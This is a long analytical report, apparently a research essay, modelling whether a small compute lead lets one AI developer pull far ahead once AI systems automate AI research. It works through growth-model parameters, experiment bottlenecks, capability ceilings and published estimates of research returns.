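Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure how much compute speeds up research by assigning random amounts of labour and experiment compute to its teams and comparing what each team achieves. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI did something similar when it ran a survey about giving up compute to keep coding agents, though it didn't ask what a team would do with more compute.

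### Whether experiments have to be large

Some of the arguments in this dispute go beyond the available data. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought has argued that compute may limit AI research less than the objection implies. Whitfill and Wu cite his essay as a summary of the debate. The main reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. They can think longer about which ideas to test, stop a failing run early, or try an idea on a small model and work out what would happen on a large one.

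Whitfill and Wu's formula accounts for extrapolation from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Human researchers already extrapolate from small tests, so a constant advantage of this kind leaves the estimate of σ unchanged. Extrapolation would weaken the bottleneck only if AI researchers kept getting better at it.

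Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep pace with the largest models, a developer can run no more of them than before, because the same algorithms also make the largest models better.

The 2025 forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers what would happen if researchers became scarcer and slower. It compares three imaginary companies that each have 10 million H100-years of compute in total.

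| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Typical mix at a leading company | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so automation should make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast, and the post's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up research would need to explain why SlowCorp's disadvantages would slow it down so much more than AutomatedCorp's advantages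 would speed it up.

The workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. The author assumes that each increase speeds up research only roughly threefold because researchers get in one another's way, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger. If 0.3 is about right for workforces of this size, having 20 percent more researchers would make A less than 6 percent faster.

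The comparison fails if today's companies already have about the right balance of people and chips. A farmer who lost 99 percent of his water would lose most of his wheat, but 100 times as much water wouldn't increase the harvest much. The author doubts that AI research is that close to the right balance, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and has remained useful throughout.

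A commenter on the post replied that the bottleneck is frontier experiments, not raw compute, and that the number of these experiments has not grown over those years. If researchers had never been able to run anything larger than AlexNet, the commenter argued, more chips might soon have stopped helping. The commenter also doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because those were too weak to show whether the methods worked.

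The author replied that a developer could choose a smaller frontier, aiming for a training run about a thousandth of the largest possible size. This would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress but allow far more experiments near that size. The commenter agreed that this was a plausible strategy. B could use it too. If B made its final training run about 17 percent smaller than A's, it could run as many near-frontier experiments as A, but its model would be slightly weaker.

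I find the argument from SlowCorp better at showing that labour matters than at showing how much.

Even the guessed 20-fold speed-up would require 2,500 times as much labour, counting both the number of workers and how fast they work, so each doubling of labour makes research only about 30 percent faster.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers considered a comparable scenario and gave a similar range. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, making 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips. The researchers thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, which works out to 7 to 36 percent faster for each doubling of labour.

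Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take, and one said experiments already had to wait for compute. They disagreed about how much of that time better researchers could save. One expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by 15 percent, and smaller experiments by 5 percent. Another expected speedups of two to four times from better design and ten times from smaller experiments. The first thought ten years of progress would still take four or five years, while the second thought 60 years of progress would take three.

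Five people are too few to settle the question, especially since Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also gave the AI researchers their own chips, whereas A and B would have to take those chips from experiments.

### Measuring experimental judgement

Since then, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has tested whether AI systems get more out of experiments than people do. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same coding agent write and run everyone's code, while the models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two experts attempted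 each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best expert attempt was the human standard.

A model's compute multiplier is how many times less computation it needs than an expert to reach the same result. If a model needs 20 hours of computation to reach a result that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

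The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. With the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 improved on a naive solution by only 14 percent more than the best expert did, and this measure has doubled about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. So the best models reach an expert's result with much less computation but then don't get far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no invention new to the literature, though the human submissions contained none either.

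The problems were easier than real research because the models could use a clear score to see whether they were making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experiments were also tiny by a leading developer's standards, and nobody had to decide which problems were worth working on.

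The most relevant result for A and B concerns inference compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions and listing the conditions under which it would abandon a run. On six problems, it got 38 percent more out of the same experiment compute than at its ordinary maximum setting, with a confidence interval from a 14 percent loss to a 118 percent gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. Inference can probably replace some experiments, but this test doesn't establish how many.

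A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030, so they will still have to run many experiments for some years.

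Poor judgement can also make extra compute useless. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test from May in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on eight H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the agent's experiment design was the limiting factor. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that more chips always speed up research.

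### A lead that pays without compounding

If experiments are the bottleneck, A's extra chips help, but improvements in its AI help much less. Suppose every experiment needs a fixed amount of an AI researcher's time, and running the AI researchers takes a fifth of each developer's research compute, the share *Slow corporations* assumes. With 20 percent more chips, A can run 20 percent more experiments, which makes its research 9.5 percent faster at λ = 0.5.

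Suppose A finds software that halves the compute needed to run its AI researchers. This frees a tenth of its research compute, enough for 11 percent more experiments and about 5 percent more speed. Even if the researchers needed no compute, A could run only 25 percent more experiments and would go about 12 percent faster, a little more than it would gain from a 20 percent compute lead.

The opposite is true if researchers can easily replace experiments. In the earlier example with σ = 2, once AI labour has grown a thousandfold, doubling it makes research about 40 percent faster, while adding 20 percent more experiment compute alone makes it less than 1 percent faster. A would then do best to use its extra chips to run more AI researchers, and every improvement in its AI would speed up the search for the next one.

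A compute bottleneck is therefore only a partial reason to expect small leads. It stops A's better AI from speeding up A's research much further, so A stays 9.5 percent faster and gains two or three days a month, ignoring the fact that A reaches harder problems first. But the bottleneck also makes it hard for B to overcome A's advantage, because B can't make up for having fewer chips by running its researchers more efficiently.

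The TasteVal results suggest that a better AI can have much the same effect as more experiment compute, because better judgement gets more out of each experiment. If judgement keeps improving as models improve, better AI can keep speeding up AI research even when experiments are scarce. The equivalence isn't exact, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another on a single chip, whereas having more chips mostly lets a developer run more experiments at the same time.

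Differences in judgement could also outweigh a small compute lead. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 was 44 percent higher than the 1.6 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that Opus 5.5 is better. If a gap of that size existed between A and B, and B had the better model, B would learn more from its experiments than A would, despite A's 20 percent lead in chips.

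## When feedback makes a lead grow

With 20 percent more compute and λ = 0.5, A's research runs 9.5 percent faster than B's even if neither company's AI improves. Once research improves the AI, A finds each improvement sooner than B and so starts using it sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by Whitfill and Wu). Whether he is right depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on whether the lead is measured in months or as a ratio of capabilities.

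### Counting doublings

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model of a developer whose chips can at first run only one automated researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the developer has learnt enough to run two researchers on the same chips.

In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

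In the other version, each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doubling times add up to eight months, so in theory the software doubles infinitely many times in that period.

Suppose B is this developer and A has 20 percent more chips. If A's extra researchers don't duplicate anyone's work, A finishes every doubling in five sixths of the time that B takes. In the slowing version, B completes its first three doublings at months 2, 5 and 9.5, and A at about months 1.7, 4.2 and 7.9. A's lead grows from ten days to seven weeks, but A is never more than one doubling ahead.

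In the accelerating version, B has completed four doublings after six months and A has completed eight, so A's software is 16 times as efficient as B's. But A finished its fourth doubling only four weeks before B did.

### The growth model

Economists describe the same process with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as do *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With compute held fixed and AI doing all the research, it becomes:

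dS/dt = c (S K)^λ S^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Software: how much research each chip can do, compared with the day both developers automated research. S starts at 1 for both |
| t | Time since that day, in months |
| dS/dt | How fast S is rising |
| K | Research compute, which stays fixed |
| λ | The parallelisation exponent: how much a larger workforce speeds up research |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find |
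| c | A constant that sets the overall pace and is the same for both |

The effective workforce is S × K, so a developer can double it by doubling its chips or by finding software that runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 1/3. When software doubles, the workforce doubles too, which speeds up research by 41 percent. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which reduces the pace by 21 percent. Together, these effects raise software's percentage growth rate by 12 percent with each doubling. If β is 0.625 instead, the added difficulty reduces the pace by 35 percent, and the growth rate falls by 8 percent with each doubling.

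The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. In the accelerating example r is 1.5, and in the slowing one it is 0.8. At r = 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for the harder problems.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by separating two feedback loops. In the first, past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. In the second, better software enlarges the workforce. A loop's strength is the percentage by which it alone speeds up discovery when S rises by 1 percent. In the formula above, the first loop has strength 1 − β and the second has strength λ. Progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1, that is, if λ is greater than β.

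Forethought defines r differently, as the whole exponent on S, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but an r of 1.5 here is only 1.17 in Forethought's notation.

The step from one developer to two is short. A has k times B's compute, so at any given level of software, A improves k^λ times as fast as B will when B gets there. A therefore goes through exactly the same sequence of software levels as B, only faster:

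A's software at time t = B's software at time k^λ × t

With k = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, A takes 11 months to reach the level that B reaches in 12. This result holds for any r, and for any formula in which the pace of research depends only on current software and A's extra compute multiplies that pace by a constant.

### Three kinds of growth

The growth model is standard, but the figures below for two developers, A and B, are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. The calculations assume that A and B start with the same software, that each developer's compute stays constant, and that neither copies the other.

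If r is below 1, the formula's solution is:

S = [1 + (β − λ) c K^λ t]^(1/(β−λ))

After a long time, the 1 inside the brackets is too small to matter. Dividing A's software by B's then leaves only the compute ratio:

A's software ÷ B's software → k^(λ/(β−λ)) = k^(r/(1−r))

For a 20 percent compute lead, the software ratio settles at 1.2 if r is 0.5, at 2.1 if r is 0.8, and at 5.2 if r is 0.9. So even when progress is slowing down, A's compute lead can eventually produce a much larger software lead. A's workforce is larger by a further 20 percent because A also has more chips to run the software on.

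If r is exactly 1, both developers' software grows exponentially, and A's grows 9.5 percent faster. If B's software doubles in efficiency every four months, A's is 1.22 times as efficient as B's after one year and 1.49 times after two. The ratio keeps growing, but it takes three and a half years to reach 2.

If r is above 1, the solution has a date at which software becomes infinite. With T as that date:

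S = (1 − t/T)^(−1/(λ−β))

A's software efficiency would become infinite sooner than B's by a factor of k^λ. For example, with λ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, if B's would become infinite after 18 months, A's would after 16.4. A's software would be about 3.6 times as efficient as B's at month 12 and 49 times as efficient at month 15.

An 18-month runaway implies that B's software first doubles in about two months. This is consistent with Eth and Davidson's rough estimate that software would double in a month or two just after AI takes over the research.

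The table compares different values of r. In every row, B's software starts out growing fast enough to double in about two months, k is 1.2, and λ is 0.5.

| r | Software ratio after 12 months | After 24 months | In the long run | B's calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 1.05 months |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 1.05 months |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 5.2 | 1.05 months |
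| 1.0 | 1.46 | 2.15 | Grows without limit | 1.05 months |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | – | Infinite at month 16.4 | 1.05 months |

The ratios approach their long-run values slowly. At r = 0.9, A's software is only 3.2 times as efficient as B's after ten years, compared with 5.2 times in the long run. The other columns are more relevant to the first year or two after automation.

The first year's lead also changes only gradually as r passes 1. After 12 months the ratio is 1.36 at r = 0.9 and 1.46 at r = 1, and it would be 1.6 at r = 1.1. Debates about a software intelligence explosion often focus on whether r is above or below 1, because that determines what happens eventually. But for two developers with nearly equal compute, only values well above 1 produce a large gap within the first year.

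Growth can also fall between the exponential and runaway cases. Forethought shows that if software's growth rate rises only with the logarithm of its level, progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time. The same rule applies to A and B, because A still passes through B's future levels 9.5 percent faster.

### Small in months, large in capability

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the calendar lag depends only on A's speed advantage and the time elapsed. At month t, B reaches the level A reached at month t ÷ k^λ, so the lag is 8.7 percent of the time since both crossed the threshold. The lag is about one month after a year and two months after two years.

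How much progress a developer makes in a month depends on r. At month 15 of the runaway example, B is only 1.3 months behind, but both developers' software is improving so fast that A's is 49 times as efficient as B's. B would match A's current system in about six weeks, yet an observer comparing the two systems that day would also be right to conclude that B had lost.

A lead in ideas is different from a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead. The forum post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects its author's earlier argument, which had treated the two as the same. The author had argued that a technological lead of between four months and three years might last through a period of rapid AI progress and give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

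The post compares two developers to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up on the ramp, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

The cars have identical engines, so they correspond to developers with equal compute and different starting dates. In the growth model, the late developer goes through the same software levels as the early one, at the same speed, so the lag never changes. Suppose A's software has already doubled once when B automates its research, which puts A about two months ahead. B stays about two months behind, but the ratio of A's software to B's, which starts at 2, can change depending on r. If r is 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.6 after a year and 1.4 after two years. If r is 1, it stays at 2. If r is 1.5, it rises to about 11 after a year.

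A compute lead lets A do research faster, but doesn't let it start earlier. A's advantage in months therefore grows slowly, and a rival's head start can easily outweigh it. Suppose B automates its research two months before A does, and A has 20 percent more compute. A gains on B by about three days a month and would need 21 months to catch up. In the runaway example, B's software becomes infinite before then, 18 months after B starts and 16 months after A starts. A's follows about two weeks later.

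The leading developers' public models have recently been weeks or a few months apart. If the developers cross the research-automation threshold at similar intervals, crossing first could matter as much as having 20 percent more compute. The compute lead matters more if automated research continues for years, because A keeps gaining days while a head start stays the same.

### A ceiling on software

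No software can be infinitely efficient. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and treats the date when the model predicts it as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Eth and Davidson say r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit for a given stock of chips. They see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems able to automate research.

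The simplest way to add a limit is to let both developers follow the runaway path until their software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and then stop improving. A thousand is only an example, since nobody knows the real limit. With r = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, B reaches this limit after 12.3 months. The table shows what happens to A with different amounts of compute.

| A's compute ÷ B's | A reaches the ceiling | A's lead over B in reaching it | Largest software ratio |
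|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Month 11.2 | 1.1 months | 2.8 |
| 2 | Month 8.7 | 3.6 months | 19 |
| 10 | Month 3.9 | 8.4 months | About 230 |

With a 20 percent compute lead, A's software is more than twice as efficient as B's only from about month 9.6 to month 11.6. The ratio peaks at 2.8 when A reaches the ceiling. B is still accelerating, so it closes the gap in about five weeks. Both then have the same software, and A keeps only the 20 percent larger workforce that its extra chips gave it at the start.

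An abrupt stop flatters A, because A enjoys full acceleration right up to the end. If research instead got steadily less productive as software approached the ceiling, the ratio would peak at about 1.9. (This version multiplies the growth rate by the share of the ceiling still left, so growth runs at half its usual rate when software is 500 times as efficient.)

A higher ceiling would let A pull much further ahead of B but would barely change how long B took to catch up. If software could improve a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, A's software would be 32 times as efficient as B's when A reached the ceiling, but B would reach it only 1.4 months later.

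With a tenfold compute lead, A reaches the ceiling when B's software is only about four times as good as at the start. A's software is then more than ten times as efficient as B's from about month 2.3 to month 9.6. B eventually closes the gap, but A has over seven months to use its advantage, compared with five weeks in the first case.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was closer to the one in the first row of the table, and the large American developers' lead over the small Chinese ones was closer to the one in the last. Even if a tenfold lead would be hard to overcome, a 20 percent lead might not be.

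### Whether a gap can only grow

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. One, the "dominance doctrine", holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most or all AI research, any capability gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", and at an ever faster pace, so even a small lead at that point would become insurmountable. Amadori and colleagues describe this view without endorsing it.

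People who expect small leads to compound cite statements of varying strength. Amodei wrote only that a temporary lead "could" become durable. Anthropic went much further in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. No such gap was apparent by June 2026, since the top position on Epoch AI's index was still changing hands every few weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of only months could be decisive if it separated roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond it.

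In the growth model, even a small compute lead makes the software ratio grow at an accelerating pace if r is above 1, software is far from its ceiling, and followers can't copy the leader. The doctrine's claim about the gap is true under these conditions, but it can fail if any of them changes.

If r is below 1, a gap that comes from a head start shrinks. In the example above, A and B had the same compute, but A's software began twice as efficient as B's. Within two years it was only 1.4 times as efficient, because A had already found the easier improvements and was working on harder problems than B. A gap that comes from extra compute grows when r is below 1, but more and more slowly, towards a fixed limit.

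If r is above 1 but there is a ceiling, the gap grows and then closes. B will close it in five weeks if A doesn't interfere, so the gap is not insurmountable. The doctrine could still be right about power, because a leader might do something irreversible while ahead. That depends on what A could do in a few weeks or months with much better AI.

Aschenbrenner's version holds up better than the general claim. It requires only that progress be fast enough for capability to change a lot in a few months, even if the lag doesn't grow. Progress is that fast by about month 12 in the runaway example, but it would not be at r = 0.5, where, by the end of the first year, B's software takes more than six months to double.

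By the same arithmetic, followers might stay within months of the leaders, as they have for years, and still fall far behind in capability. Their short lag so far is a common reason for dismissing the risk, but it doesn't show that they will stay close enough to matter.

### Missing pieces

The model leaves out copying. In a post on an effective altruism forum, Whitfill describes a follower that waits for OpenAI to build three successive models, each with the help of the last, and then uses the third to train a fourth. The follower ends up ahead after spending far less on research. Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use. The model also holds each developer's compute fixed, although a developer with better AI might earn more and buy more chips.

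The model also assumes that every improvement enters the workforce at once. But a developer often has to train a new model first, which takes about three months for a leading system, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that follows.

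Forethought calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It proves that this time must shrink rapidly towards zero for software progress to reach infinity by a particular date. If every generation takes three months, no finite improvement per generation is large enough, though progress can still be extremely fast, in steps three months apart.

When AI systems improve in distinct generations, a small lead can give A better systems only part of the time. Suppose A and B each bring a new generation into use every three months, and A does so one month before B. A's AI researchers are then a generation ahead for one month in every three and the same generation as B's for the other two. If A instead gets through generations 9.5 percent faster, it needs more than two and a half years to complete one more than B. A's advantage while it is a generation ahead could still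 be large if each generation is much better than the last.

Generations may become shorter than three months. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer whose training became 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to cut each run to a third of its length and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. A two-month run would then take about three weeks. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. A could also use its extra chips to shorten its runs, but only by about a sixth if its model were the same size as B's.

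The formula also leaves out experiments. If they limit research so much that better software adds nothing to research effort, the formula becomes dS/dt = c K^λ S^(1−β). A's calendar lead grows exactly as before, but with β = 1/3 its software is never more than 1.31 times as efficient as B's, whereas the ratio passed 49 with full feedback.

The model also simplifies by having S count researchers regardless of how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability* objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can handle at all. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

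A compute lead is less valuable if a few research tasks still need people and those tasks are the bottleneck, because A's additional automated researchers then have little to do. A 20 percent compute lead would then speed up A's research by less than 9.5 percent, perhaps by almost nothing. A developer with slightly better AI or staff could overtake A.

The omission could also make the model understate progress. Forethought calls the single-number version a "labour explosion" and describes it as something of a lower bound, because developers can also make their AI more intelligent. They would presumably do so whenever that helped more. A software ratio of 2.8 means A can run 2.8 times as many researchers per chip as B. If A has instead used its progress to build researchers who see possibilities that B's miss, the ratio may be a poor measure of what either developer can achieve.

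Finally, r is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress can accelerate by itself for a while and then stop accelerating, as bottlenecks develop or easy improvements run out. This would widen the gap between A and B and then partly close it. If r were 1.5 for the first year, A's software would be 3.6 times as efficient as B's by the end of that year. If r then fell to 0.8 and stayed there, the ratio would slowly drift back towards 2.1.

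## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

If r is 0.5, A's 20 percent compute lead never makes its software more than 1.2 times as efficient as B's. If r is 2, A's software keeps pulling further ahead until it nears a physical limit. Eth and Davidson's best guess for a fixed stock of chips is roughly 0.5 to 2, so both outcomes are consistent with the evidence.

### Estimating r from past research

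Nobody can observe r directly until AI systems do the research, so economists estimate it from past human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software efficiency doubled 1.5 times a year while the number of researchers doubled once a year, each doubling of effort went with 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so r was 1.5.

Progress in that example stayed steady only because the workforce kept doubling. If the researchers had been AI systems, a year's efficiency gains would have let the same chips run 2.8 times as many. Twice as many would have been enough to keep progress steady, so it would have accelerated.

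Software efficiency is the easier half to measure, though estimates vary widely. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for language models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running an equally good language model halved about every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

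Research effort is harder to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured it by the number of people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these results, warn that this can bias r in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields, whose numbers may have grown faster or slower than those of the researchers counted.

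The table lists central estimates from Eth and Davidson and from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column is this report's own calculation, made by putting each r into the growth model for A and B, assuming λ = 0.5 and that B's software initially doubles in about two months.

| Field | Central r | Range | A's software ÷ B's after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.3 |
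| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | 1.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.0 |
| Computer vision (earlier analysis) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | – | 6.0 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Infinite at month 11.6 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1, and it does so narrowly. Language models are also the most relevant field, since they will probably do the automated research. But the results depend heavily on the estimation method. The two estimates for computer vision differ by only 0.14, yet A's lead after a year is 2.0 under one and 2.6 under the other.

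Eth and Davidson then adjust the historical figures by judgement. Most of the figures leave out both improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better tools, and new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. Each omission might justify doubling r, which brings their guess to between 1 and 4. They halve this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which wouldn't be the case in a software intelligence explosion. These adjustments are larger than most of the differences in r between fields.

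Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. A would reach that level before B, but its software would never be more than about 1.5 times as efficient as B's.

### Tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

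Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly research would accelerate after full automation. They average the fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, the growth rate of software rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, each time software doubles, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.

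For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and add up nine doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The λ in this calculation, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once would make research 2.6 times as fast. But λ is usually included because researchers duplicate one another's work, which would make the speedup less than twofold. *Efficiency vs Capability* caps λ at 1. It also notes that past growth rates give a much better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either value alone.

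That matters a great deal for A and B. The table below compares Chan and colleagues' λ with the 0.5 used in the earlier examples. Both cases use their ratio r of about 1.39 and their first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| | λ = 1.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until progress is ten times as fast | 17 months | About 44 months |
| A's speed relative to B's | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| B's calendar lag after 12 months | 2.7 months | 1.05 months |
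| A's software ÷ B's after 12 months | 5.9 | 1.25 |

Most of the debate has been about r, but λ determines both how much extra speed A gets from its chips and how sharply progress accelerates. Two people could therefore agree on r and still disagree about whether a 20 percent compute lead matters within a year.

The 17-month estimate could also be too long. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, even though they expect the automated workforce to be far larger than the human one. If the first doubling took two months instead of 4.5, the tenfold speed-up would take under eight months.

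They give two other reasons to distrust estimates of r. Existing estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of the automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Economists have also tested these formulas on fields that grew by a few percent a year, so the formulas may not hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

The published estimates are not fully independent. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and Whitfill also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. These papers agree partly because they share data and a model.

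### When people still do some of the work

Most estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* instead models a case where AI keeps taking over more of the work but never quite all of it. In this model, acceleration lasts only if efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do both increase fast enough.

More efficient AI isn't enough alone, because the tasks left to people limit total research effort. Tadepalli assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Automating half the tasks could then raise research effort to at most about 6 times what the staff would achieve alone, however many AI researchers the company ran. Automating 90 percent would raise the limit to about 370 times. But automating more tasks isn't enough alone either, because it spreads the same number of AI researchers over more work,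 and only greater efficiency increases that number.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed standard, giving half the weight to one that uses the prices of open models. By this average, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

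For the share of tasks, he uses METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. By his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, and the returns come to 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

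The 3.45 figure is uncertain. The baseline estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, while much research has neither.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges he considered plausible, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. In another 37 percent, only efficiency fell short. When the combinations are ranked by efficiency growth, both conditions held in none of the slowest fifth and 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

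In Tadepalli's model, the value of A's extra chips depends heavily on which condition is harder to meet. If efficiency is the constraint, research effort eventually becomes proportional to compute, and A's 20 percent lead counts in full. If the tasks that need people are the constraint, effort depends on the number of staff, and A's extra chips add almost nothing. Tadepalli found efficiency to be the tighter constraint in 80 percent of cases, which favours A.

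Returns of 1.07 are too close to 1 to support much confidence in a runaway lead. This estimate is also calculated as if all software progress came from staff, although companies were adding compute for experiments too. Using Tadepalli's figure for research growth, which includes both staff and compute, would lower the estimate to 0.8.

### Discoveries that pay only at large scale

Growth in compute may have contributed more to past software progress than these estimates suggest, because some discoveries save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

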